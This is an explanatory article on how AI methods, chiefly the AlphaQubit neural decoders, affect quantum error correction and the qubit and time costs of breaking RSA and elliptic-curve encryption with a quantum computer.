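# AI, quantum error correction and how soon today's encryption could be broken

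## What a code-breaking quantum computer needs and where AI enters

A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits, or qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1 (a superposition) until measured. It would be enormously faster than an ordinary computer at solving a few mathematical problems, and the difficulty of two of those problems protects most of the internet. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break that protection, but anyone who had one could read intercepted traffic and forge the digital signatures that phones, banks and AI chips use to identify trusted software.

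Engineers call that future machine a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. GAO's *Quantum Cybersecurity Strategy*, a report from the audit office of the US Congress, defines it as a quantum computer capable of breaking certain cryptography. Here, the term means one that can break deployed public-key cryptography in a useful time, since a machine that took a century over each key would pose no practical threat.

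### Two hard problems and one quantum algorithm

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely. Each party publishes one key and keeps a matching private key, and the scheme is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from N, which is called factoring, is so slow that nobody has publicly done it for an N of 2,048 bits (617 digits), a common size.

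Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point P that results from adding a standard starting point G to itself k times. Repeated doubling makes it possible to compute P from k in a few hundred additions. Recovering k from P is called the discrete logarithm problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best known method on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses that depend on this difficulty: web traffic, encrypted messaging, electronic passports, remote login to cloud servers, and the signatures on firmware and on the operating system a device loads at start-up. Elliptic-curve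 keys are almost ten times shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, which suits small devices but also means a smaller quantum computer can break them.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives methods whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the input's length. With every method then known for ordinary computers, the number of steps grew much faster.

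Both methods turn the problem into a search for a period, the interval at which a sequence repeats. For N = 15, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. Of its two neighbours, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. (This fails for some starting numbers, and one then picks another.) With a 2,048-bit N, the sequence is far too long to write out. A quantum computer puts the exponent into a superposition of all its possible values, computes the power for all of them in one pass, and applies a Fourier transform, which makes most outcomes cancel and leaves those that reveal the period. The elliptic-curve version looks for a period in two directions at once. The sum uG + vP is the same when u falls by k and v rises by 1, so the repeating pattern contains the private key.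 In both versions, nearly all the work is in the middle step, which is doing long arithmetic on a superposition without disturbing it.

### Noisy qubits and the checks that catch their errors

A quantum computation is easy to spoil. Shor himself expected the worst obstacles to be disturbance from the environment and imprecise operations, and he expected both to get worse as the machine grew. Thirty years later, *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) reported that the best many-qubit machines had only recently reached 99.9% accuracy on operations that link two qubits, while many applications need error rates below one in ten billion. At 99.9% accuracy, a run of a few thousand operations is likely to fail, and an attack on RSA needs billions.

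A physical qubit, such as a superconducting circuit or a single trapped atom, can go wrong in two basic ways. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1. A phase flip leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but reverses the sign between them in a superposition, which ruins the cancellation that Shor's algorithm depends on.

An ordinary computer would guard against such faults by keeping copies and comparing them, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. *Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012) explains how to get around this by measuring several qubits jointly. A joint check on two qubits can show whether they agree without revealing the value of either. Another compares their phases, and the two checks do not disturb each other, so the machine can keep repeating them while the stored data stays intact. Quantum error correction spreads one reliable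 qubit, the logical qubit, over many physical ones and runs such checks continually.

The most tested arrangement is the surface code, which lays the qubits out on a flat grid and checks only neighbours against each other. Google's *AlphaQubit tackles one of quantum computing's biggest challenges* shows a small example with nine data qubits in a three-by-three square and eight more that check them. Four of the checks detect bit flips and four detect phase flips. Checks inside the square compare four data qubits each, and those along the edge compare two.

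A bit flip on the central data qubit changes the results of the two bit-flip checks that touch it, while a flip at a corner changes only one. The running record of these results is called the syndrome. It has to cover many rounds because the check qubits can also give faulty readings. These usually disappear in the next round, whereas a real flip on a data qubit leaves its checks changed.

A decoder is the classical program that reads the syndrome and infers whether errors have changed the information stored in the logical qubit. Different physical errors can have the same effect on that information, so the decoder needs to infer only the effect, not the exact error. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2026) defines the task this way. Once the decoder has inferred the effect, the control software can account for it when interpreting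 later measurements, so the machine doesn't have to correct the qubits physically.

A decoder can choose the wrong correction, as the nine-qubit square shows. Suppose two of the three data qubits along one line across the square flip at about the same time. The checks then give the same results as if only the third qubit had flipped. One flip is more likely than two, so a good decoder flips the third qubit to correct it. All three qubits on the line have now flipped, from one side of the square to the other. No check detects this, so the logical qubit's value changes unnoticed. The smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without triggering a check is called the code distance, d, and for this patch it is three.

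The number of possible explanations grows rapidly on larger patches. Lee and colleagues point out that perfect decoding is intractable in general (#P-complete), so practical decoders approximate. The usual approximation, called matching, pairs up the changed checks through the most likely chains of errors. A closer approximation means fewer logical errors on the same hardware, so researchers began training neural networks to decode.

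### The threshold, and what distance buys

A larger patch has more places where errors can occur, but it also takes more errors to corrupt the logical qubit. Whether enlarging the patch helps therefore depends on the physical error rate p. The two effects balance at a rate called the threshold, which Fowler and colleagues put at about 1% per operation for the surface code. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) describes how enlarging the patch makes the logical qubit worse above the threshold but reduces its errors exponentially below it.

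For a surface code below the threshold, the logical error rate per round of checks, ε, approximately follows

$$\varepsilon_d \propto \left(\frac{p}{p_{\rm thr}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

The exponent counts the errors it takes to fool a good decoder, which is two at distance 3, as in the example above, and three at distance 5. Raising the distance by two therefore divides the logical error rate by a constant, the suppression factor:

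$$\Lambda = \frac{\varepsilon_d}{\varepsilon_{d+2}} \approx \frac{p_{\rm thr}}{p}$$

Distance costs hardware. A patch has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, so one logical qubit needs

$$n = 2d^2 - 1$$

physical qubits. That is 17 at distance 3, 49 at distance 5 and 1,249 at distance 25.

Experiments crossed the threshold only recently. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025), a survey of published results, records an early surface-code test in which going from distance 3 to distance 5 only reduced the error per round from 3.028% to 2.914%. In the 2024 Google experiment, Λ was 2.14 and the distance-7 patch had an error rate of 0.143% per round.

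That is still far from what breaking encryption requires. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, targets one error in 10¹⁵ per logical qubit per round. Starting from an error rate of 0.143%, with a Λ of 2.14, a patch would need distance 81, or 13,121 physical qubits per logical qubit. With a Λ of 4, it would need distance 49, or 4,801 physical qubits. Gidney estimates that distance 25 is enough because he assumes every operation fails only 0.1% of the time. A real chip also has noisy measurements, idle periods and stray interactions between qubits.

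This extrapolation is crude, and it may overestimate the hardware's performance because the formula treats errors as independent. When Google's team ran a simpler code, which guards against only one type of flip, at distances up to 29, the error rate stopped falling at around 10⁻¹⁰. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits together, and the team did not know why. Increasing the distance further may not fix this problem.

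### What an attack costs

Four quantities set the size and speed of a CRQC.

The number of logical qubits is the attack's working memory. Most of the work of running it comes from Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1, and enough of these gates together can perform any arithmetic. Unlike simpler operations, each one uses up specially prepared quantum states, which separate regions of the machine, called factories, have to keep producing. The number of physical qubits per logical qubit depends on the code, on Λ and on how low the error rate has to be. The last quantity is the time per operation, which includes the cycle of checks and the reaction time, the delay before the control system has decoded a result and can act on it.

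| Cost factor | 2,048-bit RSA (Gidney) | 256-bit elliptic curve (Babbush and colleagues) | AI use that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | about 1,400 | 1,200 | circuit search |
| Toffoli gates | 6.5 billion | 90 million | circuit search |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit | 1,352 in use, 430 in dense storage | under 420 on average, factories included | decoding, code design, calibration |
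| Time per operation | 1 µs check cycle, 10 µs reaction | 1 µs check cycle, 10 µs reaction | faster decoding |
| Whole attack | about 900,000 physical qubits, 5 days | under 500,000 physical qubits, 23 minutes | |

The RSA column shows how the factors combine. At the busiest moment, 1,280 logical qubits sit idle in dense storage, which takes 550,400 physical qubits. Another 131 are in active use and take 177,112, or 1,352 each rather than 1,249 because Gidney leaves some spacing between patches. The region that carries out the gates, including the factories, adds 170,352. The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million. Each run lasts about 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) needed 20 million qubits on the same hardware assumptions, so the whole reduction came from better algorithms and better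 error correction, though the run is now longer.

Lowering one factor can raise another. Babbush and colleagues cite an elliptic-curve design that needs only 1,100 logical qubits but uses more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Such a long computation needs a lower error rate and therefore larger patches, which cancel out the saving from using fewer logical qubits. Their second design uses 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates, and finishes in 18 minutes.

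The time per operation depends heavily on what the qubits are made of. Elementary operations on trapped ions and neutral atoms are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting and photonic machines, so an attack that takes minutes on one machine could take days on another with the same number of logical qubits. An attack that takes days is still fast enough to break a key that stays in use for years.

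### Where AI acts on those costs

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of AI in quantum software into seven groups. Several, such as writing and debugging code, help the field generally. Four directly affect the resources an attack would need.

The choice of decoder affects Λ. Google's team decoded the data from its distance-7 experiment twice, getting a Λ of 2.14 with a neural network and 2.04 with a strong matching decoder tuned by reinforcement learning. The effect of this difference compounds with distance. By the same formulas, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ with the matching decoder would require distance 87 and 15,137 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 13,121 for the neural network. The neural network would therefore save about 13% of the physical qubits, if the extrapolation holds. Both decoders ran offline,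 after the experiment. In an attack, decoding time is part of the reaction time, so a decoder that cannot keep up slows every Toffoli gate or stops the computation.

Code design aims to reduce the 2d² − 1 physical qubits that the surface code needs for each logical qubit. The surface code tolerates relatively high error rates, but other codes pack more logical qubits into the same hardware. Many of them require connections between distant qubits or are harder to decode. AI programs search for codes that save qubits while limiting these drawbacks.

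Calibration means finding and maintaining the control settings at which each qubit works best. It lowers p, and since Λ is roughly the threshold divided by p, a modest improvement on the chip compounds in the same way as a better decoder. Google's team called calibration and longer-lived qubits crucial to reducing logical errors further.

Circuit search reduces the figures in the first two rows of the table without changing the hardware. Long and colleagues ran an open contest in which people and their AI agents shrank the circuit for adding two curve points, the step that dominates the elliptic-curve attack. The product of logical qubits and Toffoli gates fell by 86.1% from the contest's own starting circuit. The result is a little under half the score reported for Google's unpublished circuit, though the two are not calculated in quite the same way.

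Some of these gains apply more widely than others. An ordinary computer can test a new circuit within an hour, and the saving then applies to every CRQC, but a calibration method has to be shown to work on each new kind of chip. Gains on different rows of the table roughly multiply, so a circuit with half as many logical qubits, on patches 13% smaller, would need well under half the storage.

### Attacking the mathematics instead

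Besides bringing a code-breaking quantum computer closer, AI can make today's encryption breakable sooner by finding new attacks on the mathematical problems it relies on. Such an attack may not need a quantum computer.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always been there, regardless of who wrote the software. The companies had already told the US government, and they do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public. According to the statement, the findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, the public-key schemes meant to resist quantum computers, because they use different mathematics. Both companies now plan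 to move their own systems to these schemes by mid-2027, having previously allowed several years.

Defenders would probably get much more warning of a quantum attack than of a mathematical one. However good decoders and circuits become, someone still has to manufacture several hundred thousand working qubits and keep them stable for the length of the attack, and a project of that size is hard to hide. A mathematical attack, if efficient enough, could run on existing computers from the day someone finds it, and the finder may keep quiet. Post-quantum schemes are designed to resist Shor's algorithm, but they may not resist a new attack of some other kind, so confidence in them depends on how long and how hard people and AI models have tried to break them.

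## How AlphaQubit learns to decode errors

In November 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published AlphaQubit in *Nature*. It is a neural network that decodes the surface code, and on data from one of Google's quantum chips it made fewer mistakes than any earlier decoder. The paper, *Learning high-accuracy error decoding for quantum processors* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2024), treats decoding as a prediction problem. The network takes in the syndrome round by round and returns the probability that errors have flipped the value of the logical qubit.

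The training examples come from memory experiments. Experimenters prepare the logical qubit in a known state, repeat the checks for a set number of rounds, and then measure all the data qubits. One row or column of those measurements gives a raw reading of the logical value, which errors may have flipped. The experimenters know the starting state, so they can tell whether the reading is wrong. Each run supplies one example, a syndrome labeled with whether the reading was flipped. When the decoder is in use, software reverses the raw reading if the predicted probability of a flip is above one half.

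The usual score for a decoder is the logical error rate per round, ε. It relates to the chance E of a wrong answer after n rounds by

$$E(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-2\varepsilon)^n\right]$$

The decoder's chance of being wrong levels off at one half, the same as guessing, because a second logical error cancels the first.

### Matching and what it leaves out

Most decoders work from detection events, which occur when a check gives a different result from the round before. A single fault usually causes two. A flipped data qubit usually sets off two neighbouring checks, as in the nine-qubit square, while a false reading sets off the same check twice, once when it appears and again when it goes away.

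Minimum-weight perfect matching, the standard method without AI, turns this into a problem about a graph. Every check in every round is a point. A line joins two points if some single fault would trigger both, and other lines run to the edge of the patch, where a fault can trigger just one. Each line has a weight that depends on the probability p of its fault:

$$w = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If faults are independent, the most likely set of faults is the one that accounts for every event with the smallest total weight, and fast algorithms can find it. A fault with a probability of 1% has weight 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.1% has weight 6.9. If either a single 0.1% fault or a chain of two 1% faults could explain a pair of events, matching picks the single fault, because its weight of 6.9 is less than the chain's total of 9.2. This is the right choice, because the single fault happens about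 once in 1,000 rounds and the chain about once in 10,000.

Real faults are often not independent, and some cause more than two events. A qubit can suffer a bit flip and a phase flip at once, which triggers checks of both kinds. Plain matching puts the two kinds on separate graphs, so it treats one fault as two unrelated ones. Correlated matching partly corrects this by lowering the weight of a fault in one graph when the corresponding fault is indicated in the other. In distance-11 simulations by Bausch and colleagues, plain matching had an error rate of about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per round and correlated matching about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. AlphaQubit reached about 9 × 10⁻⁶ on the same data, a smaller improvement than the one from plain to correlated matching.

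Leakage is harder to fit into a graph. A superconducting qubit has more than two energy levels and sometimes ends up in a third one that is neither 0 nor 1. It can stay there for several rounds, causing the checks around it to give misleading results, and can pass the leakage to a neighbour. *Learning to Decode the Surface Code with a Recurrent, Transformer-Based Neural Network* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaQubit work, added 0.1% leakage to simulations at distance 7. The network's error rate rose by about 30%, while that of a matching decoder with no information about leakage rose by 60–80%.

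Matching decoders also usually work with rounded measurements. Reading out a superconducting qubit produces a microwave signal whose strength and timing vary continuously, and the electronics round it to 0 or 1. A reading that barely counted as a 1 then carries the same weight as a clear 1. Engineers can account for how clear each reading was by adjusting the decoder's weights, but they have to design the adjustment by hand.

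Matching has another limitation, which would remain even with a perfect noise model. It looks for the single most likely set of faults, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, that set may not have the most likely effect on the logical qubit. Suppose the most likely set has a probability of 3 in 1,000 and does not flip the logical qubit, while four other sets have a probability of 1 in 1,000 each and all flip it. Matching would return "no flip", although a flip is more likely by four to three.

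A tensor-network decoder approximates the full sum over explanations. It was the most accurate decoder for Google's data before AlphaQubit, but it takes too much computation to be practical for large codes. Like matching, it also depends on a noise model that somebody has to write down or fit. If the model omits some of the chip's noise, a more complete sum won't correct the omission. A neural network can learn from the chip's data instead.

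### One summary per check

AlphaQubit keeps a running summary of each check's history, stored as a list of numbers. A distance-5 patch has 24 checks, each with its own summary, and a distance-11 patch has 120.

In every round, the network receives each check's latest result and whether it changed. These contain almost the same information, but Bausch and colleagues got better accuracy by supplying both. Where the hardware provides graded signals, the inputs are the probabilities that the result is a 1 and that the qubit has leaked. The network combines each check's inputs with a learned tag for the check's position to produce a list of numbers the same length as the summary. It then adds this list to the summary and multiplies the result by 0.707, which stops the numbers growing from one round to the next.

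Three layers then pass information between the checks. Their main operation is attention, which comes from the transformer, the design behind large language models. For each check, the network computes how relevant every other check currently is and mixes in information from their summaries accordingly. Two events on opposite sides of the patch can therefore influence each other directly, much as matching can pair them. The layers also use convolutions, which are common in image recognition, to combine information from neighboring checks on the grid.

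The same layers run again in the next round with the same learned parameters, which makes the network recurrent. Its memory use stays the same however long the experiment lasts. In simulation, a network trained on runs of 25 rounds kept its accuracy for at least 100,000 rounds. After the final round, a readout stage rearranges the summaries to match the data qubits, averages them along rows or columns, and produces the probability of a flip.

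Building the code's layout into the network seems to matter a great deal. Bausch and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, without this structure. It worked up to distance 7 but failed at distance 11, even with 200 million parameters, compared with AlphaQubit's 5.4 million.

### Training on simulated errors, then real ones

Training penalizes the network by −ln q on each example, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.11 when q is 90% and 2.3 when q is 10%. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives the true probability. Its outputs were well calibrated in simulation, where about 80% of runs with a predicted 80% chance of a logical flip had one.

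Calibrated probabilities are useful because they identify doubtful runs. In simulation at distance 11, discarding the least certain 0.2% of runs cut the error rate by a factor of about 20. A computation can't throw away its data halfway through, but the factories that prepare special states for Toffoli gates can reject a bad batch and start again.

A network like this needs billions of examples, far more than the available experiments supplied, so training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from simulated runs, which an ordinary computer can generate quickly. Simulated runs also have better labels, because the simulator can compute what the answer would have been after every round. A real run reveals the logical value only at the end, since measuring it earlier would destroy the state. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of runs from the real chip, so that the network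 learns how the chip differs from the simulation.

Bausch and colleagues tried three noise models for pretraining. One was fitted to the pattern of events in the experimental data, one used the chip's calibration measurements, and one was a generic model of superconducting hardware with only its overall noise level set to match. The first two gave better results before fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap.

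### Results on the Sycamore chip

The real data came from Google's earlier surface-code experiment on its Sycamore chip. The experiment used four patches of distance 3 and one of distance 5. It had two versions, which started the logical qubit in different kinds of state. In each version, every patch was run 50,000 times at each of 13 lengths, from 1 to 25 rounds, for a total of 6.5 million runs.

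Each network handled one patch and one version. Half of its runs were set aside for testing, which left 325,000. The network trained on 258,440 of these, going through them about 120 times, and the rest were used to decide when to stop training. By comparison, pretraining used up to 2 billion simulated runs.

| Decoder | Error per round, distance 3 | Error per round, distance 5 | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
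| Tensor network | 3.028% | 2.915% | 1.039 |
| AlphaQubit | 2.901% | 2.748% | 1.056 |

Every version of matching in the comparison, including correlated matching, had higher error rates than both AlphaQubit and the tensor network. AlphaQubit's results come from averaging the predictions of 20 separately trained networks. Averaging accounts for 0.08 percentage points of the improvement at distance 5, so a typical single network would still have beaten the tensor network.

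Researchers had tried a neural decoder on this data before AlphaQubit. Bausch and colleagues report that the recurrent network in *Neural network decoder for near-term surface-code experiments* (2023) came close to the best earlier result at distance 3 but did worse than the tensor network at distance 5.

At distance 5, AlphaQubit made about 6% fewer errors than the tensor network, a real but small gain. By the formula above, both would give the wrong answer in nearly 40% of 25-round runs. When AlphaQubit had only been pretrained on the same fitted noise model that the tensor network used, the two performed equally well. AlphaQubit became more accurate than the tensor network after fine-tuning on real runs. This suggests that the tensor network was already using the noise model about as well as it could, and that the remaining errors came from things the model left out.

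### Larger patches, in simulation

No chip available for the study could run patches beyond distance 5, so Bausch and colleagues simulated a chip that could, with much lower error rates than Sycamore's. They thought hardware might reach those rates within several years. The simulation included leakage, graded measurements and cross-talk, which is unwanted interaction between operations running at the same time. They pretrained AlphaQubit on the generic noise model, then fine-tuned it on 100 million runs from this simulator in place of experimental data.

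AlphaQubit was the most accurate decoder at every distance from 3 to 11. The comparison was fair because the correlated-matching decoder also received the graded measurements and had weights tuned to the simulated noise. The matching decoder made 1.25 times as many errors as AlphaQubit at distances 3 and 11, and 1.4 times as many at distance 9.

AlphaQubit's smaller lead at distance 11 matters for any forecast. A decoder that is better by the same factor at every distance has the same Λ as its rival, so its advantage doesn't grow with code distance. At a Λ of about 4, roughly that of this simulated chip, reducing errors by a factor of 1.25 is equivalent to only a sixth of a two-unit increase in code distance. Bausch and colleagues think the lead shrank because larger patches need more training. The 2023 version of the work also notes that a neural decoder's Λ depends partly on how well it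 has been trained.

### Results on Willow

Google's team next tested AlphaQubit on Willow, the chip used in the distance-7 experiment described above. They improved the decoder's memory mechanism because these runs lasted up to 250 rounds. They trained the networks first on a generic noise model, then on a model fitted to a short calibration run, and finally on real data. The supplement to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* gives the error rates for each decoder.

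| Code distance | Matching | Neural network | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.712% | 0.650% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.349% | 0.303% | 13% |
| 7 | 0.171% | 0.143% | 16% |

Here the network's lead does grow with distance, which is why its Λ is higher (2.14 against 2.04). The matching decoder combined 51 variants of matching, and reinforcement learning had tuned its weights, so even the "non-AI" column includes some machine learning.

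The neural network only tied with matching on data from a smaller Willow chip with 72 qubits, where the team ran distance-5 patches in the experiment that tested real-time decoding. When the team decoded that data afterwards, the error rates were 0.269% with the neural network and 0.270% with matching. One possible reason is a lack of data, since this experiment supplied only 1,700 training runs for each length, compared with 19,880 on the larger chip.

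Google's team trained and tested the network on alternate runs from the same session. In practice it would have to be trained beforehand, and it might then do worse because a chip's behaviour drifts. The team checked this in a series of experiments spread over 15 hours. For each experiment, they fine-tuned the network on runs from the previous one and a short calibration run at the start of the new one. The accuracy was about the same as with alternate runs. This suggests that the network can cope with drift over hours, but the experiments were too short to show much about drift over the weeks or months a large machine might operate.

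AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a running quantum chip, so its successor, AlphaQubit 2, was designed to be faster.

### What a more accurate decoder is worth

Bausch and colleagues estimate that factoring a 2,000-bit number requires an error rate of about one in 10¹² per logical operation. (Gidney's more recent design has the stricter target of one in 10¹⁵ per round, used in the earlier estimate.) For a rough calculation, treat 10⁻¹² as the target per round and start from Willow's 0.143% at distance 7. If every step of two in distance divides the error rate by the same Λ, then

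$$\varepsilon_d = \frac{0.00143}{\Lambda^{(d-7)/2}}$$

The error rate has to fall by a factor of 1.43 billion. The number of steps is the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of Λ, rounded up. The qubit counts again follow from 2d² − 1.

| Λ | What it represents | Steps | Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | Willow with matching | 30 | 67 | 8,977 |
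| 2.14 | Willow with the neural network | 28 | 63 | 7,937 |
| 4 | a much better chip | 16 | 39 | 3,041 |

Starting the first row from matching's own 0.171% would give the same distance. The neural network saves 1,040 physical qubits per logical qubit, or 12%, which is well worth having because it requires no change to the quantum chip. Raising Λ from 2.14 to 4 saves another 62%, but no decoder could do that alone unless existing decoders were far less accurate than they could be.

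Better hardware could plausibly reduce logical errors further. In simulations for the Willow experiment, halving every component's error rate raised the error-suppression factor Λ to about 4.5. The benefit grows with code distance. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* estimates that halving physical errors would cut the logical error rate of a distance-27 patch by four orders of magnitude.

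Between Sycamore and Willow, better hardware raised Λ much more than a better decoder had. On Sycamore, replacing the tensor network with AlphaQubit raised Λ from 1.039 to 1.056. Willow's components had roughly half the errors of Sycamore's, and with a similar neural decoder Λ rose to 2.14. Most of that improvement came from longer-lived qubits, which the team attributes largely to changes in the qubits' design and cleaner manufacturing.

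A better chip needs fewer increases in code distance to reach a target error rate, so a decoder's advantage compounds over fewer steps. Ignoring the rounding to whole steps, a 5% increase in Λ saves about 11% of the physical qubits when Λ is 2.04, but only about 5% when Λ is 4. This suggests that decoding accuracy is most valuable while hardware is still mediocre.

This assumes that Λ stays constant out to distances several times larger than anyone has tested. Simulations based on the 72-qubit chip offer some support, with values between 2.0 and 2.2 for each step up to distance 13. But they depended on an operation that clears leakage from the data qubits in every round. Without it, Λ fell to about 1 at large distances, which means adding qubits no longer helps. The simulations also left out the unexplained hourly error bursts, which kept the simpler code's error rate from falling below about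 10⁻¹⁰. That is a hundred times worse than the target, so making the patch bigger may not be enough to reach any of the three rows on present hardware.

### Running out of hard examples

One objection to learned decoders is that they need examples of logical errors to train on, and error correction is meant to make those errors rare. At a logical error rate of 10⁻⁵ per round, only 0.025% of 25-round runs end in a logical error. At 10⁻¹², a chip that takes 1.1 microseconds per round would have a logical error about once every 13 days.

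The main difficulty is that runs a reasonably good decoder gets wrong become scarce, and the decoder has little left to learn from the others. Labels don't run out, because every memory experiment still ends with a known right answer. The number of runs is a smaller problem, since ten million runs of 25 rounds take less than five minutes of error checking at Willow's speed, not counting the time between runs.

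AlphaQubit already showed signs of this at distance 11. Late in training it was classifying most examples correctly, and fine-tuning needed around 10 million runs to bring a significant improvement, since 100,000 to a million were not enough. The amount of pretraining also grew with distance, but the rate depended so heavily on the training settings that Bausch and colleagues were reluctant to extrapolate it.

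One approach is to train on simulated data, where examples are easy to generate and the noise can be increased. Lee and colleagues describe work by Peters on training at an artificially high error rate, so that a larger share of the examples are ones a standard decoder gets wrong but a better one would get right. If the rate is too high, though, many syndromes become so ambiguous that their labels are close to random. Peters found consistent improvements, but only on a simple classical code and a distance-3 surface code, far short of distance 39. Bausch and colleagues also found that AlphaQubit benefited from training on more noise than it would later face.

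In simulated tests at distances up to 11, AlphaQubit performed as well as correlated matching, the standard method, before any fine-tuning. It had been pretrained using only the generic noise model. If that continued at larger distances, AlphaQubit would lose its lead without enough useful real data, but it would not do worse than the standard method.

Hard examples can also come from the chip. Bausch and colleagues suggest collecting the runs that an existing decoder gets wrong or is unsure about, or deliberately adding errors to the hardware. Google's team has already added errors of adjustable strength on Willow, though its purpose was to measure how the logical error rate responds.

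A decoder can also learn from small patches, where failures are common. Bausch and colleagues trained a single network on all distances from 3 to 11, and it was as accurate as networks trained for each distance separately. The Willow team used a similar idea to tune matching. Failures in a distance-29 version of the simpler code were too rare to guide the tuning, so the team tuned the weights on 25 distance-5 sections of it.

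These methods should work well for ordinary local noise, which looks much the same on a small patch as on a large one. They seem less promising for rare events that spread over a wide area, such as the hourly bursts, because a small patch can't show the full pattern and nobody can simulate such an event properly without understanding its cause. These errors may matter most once the ordinary ones are under control.

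Computing with a logical qubit also differs from storing one. Logical operations join patches and change which checks the machine performs, so they produce patterns that a memory experiment never contains. Bausch and colleagues propose training a separate component for each type of operation and combining the components as a computation requires, but they had not tested this.

They expected correlated matching to remain a strong competitor, and named distance 25 as a milestone that AlphaQubit still had to reach with competitive accuracy. By the end of 2024, AlphaQubit had been tested up to distance 11 in simulation and distance 7 on a chip. Even in the most favourable row of the table above, the required distance is 39.

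## Decoding fast enough to keep up with the machine

AlphaQubit worked on recorded data, so it didn't matter how long each answer took. But in a real computation, a superconducting chip finishes a round of checks about every microsecond, and it can't pause while the decoder catches up, because idle qubits pick up errors too. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) puts AlphaQubit's speed at 20 µs per round on a distance-3 patch, the smallest in Google's experiments, which is about twenty times too slow.

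### How a backlog grows

The machine can usually keep running without the decoder's latest answer, because the control software needs that answer only to interpret later measurements. Toffoli gates are the exception, because using one of their specially prepared states involves measuring a logical qubit and choosing the next operation based on the result. If errors have flipped the result, the machine will choose the wrong operation, so it has to wait until the decoder has worked through every round up to that measurement.

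The chip keeps running checks during the wait, and the decoder must process those extra rounds before the next gate of this kind. Suppose the decoder takes f times as long to process a round as the chip takes to produce one. Each wait then creates a backlog that takes f times as long to clear, and after k gates in sequence an initial wait of w₀ has become

$$w_k = f^k\, w_0$$

If a decoder is only 10% too slow (f = 1.1) and the initial wait is 10 µs, the wait grows to 0.14 seconds after 100 gates, 32 minutes after 200 and ten months after 300. Gidney's attack on RSA needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. Scheduling can give the machine other work while it waits, but it can't make up for a decoder that keeps falling behind.

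If f is below 1, the backlog clears and the wait settles at a roughly constant length. Engineers therefore measure two kinds of speed. Throughput is the number of rounds a decoder can process per second, which must be at least the number the chip produces. Delay, or latency, is the time between the last round of checks and the answer. A decoder can have both high throughput and a long delay, just as a factory can turn out a car every minute even if each car takes a day to build.

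A constant delay still lets a computation finish, but can make it take much longer. The elliptic-curve attack designed by Babbush and colleagues has 90 million Toffoli gates and allows 10 µs for the machine to react to each measurement. If every gate waits for the one before, these reactions take up 15 of the 23 minutes they estimate for the whole attack. With a delay of 500 µs, the same gates would take 12.5 hours, and the stored qubits would have to survive all that time.

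Machines built from atoms allow more time for decoding. A round of checks takes about a millisecond on neutral atoms or trapped ions, roughly a thousand times as long as on a superconducting chip, so a decoder that is far too slow for the chip can be fast enough for atoms or ions. Decoding may not be the only slow step, though. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms*, a 2026 design study, combined measurements of real control hardware with simulated syndromes and found that reading the atoms with a camera and decoding on a graphics processor (GPU) took the most time.

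### AlphaQubit 2

In December 2025, Google's researchers described a faster successor to AlphaQubit in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025). Like AlphaQubit, the new decoder keeps a running summary for each check, but its network does its work in a different order.

In the original AlphaQubit, each round had to pass through the whole network, including the compute-heavy attention step, before the next could start. AlphaQubit 2 uses light recurrent layers to carry each check's summary forward in time, and attention layers between them to mix information across the patch at a single moment. Since the attention layers no longer pass anything forward in time, the hardware can run them for many moments at once. The network also merges several rounds into one step before processing them (six for the surface code in simulation),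 which Senior and colleagues found did not reduce accuracy. AlphaQubit 2 runs faster than the original even though it is larger, with 32 million parameters against 5.4 million.

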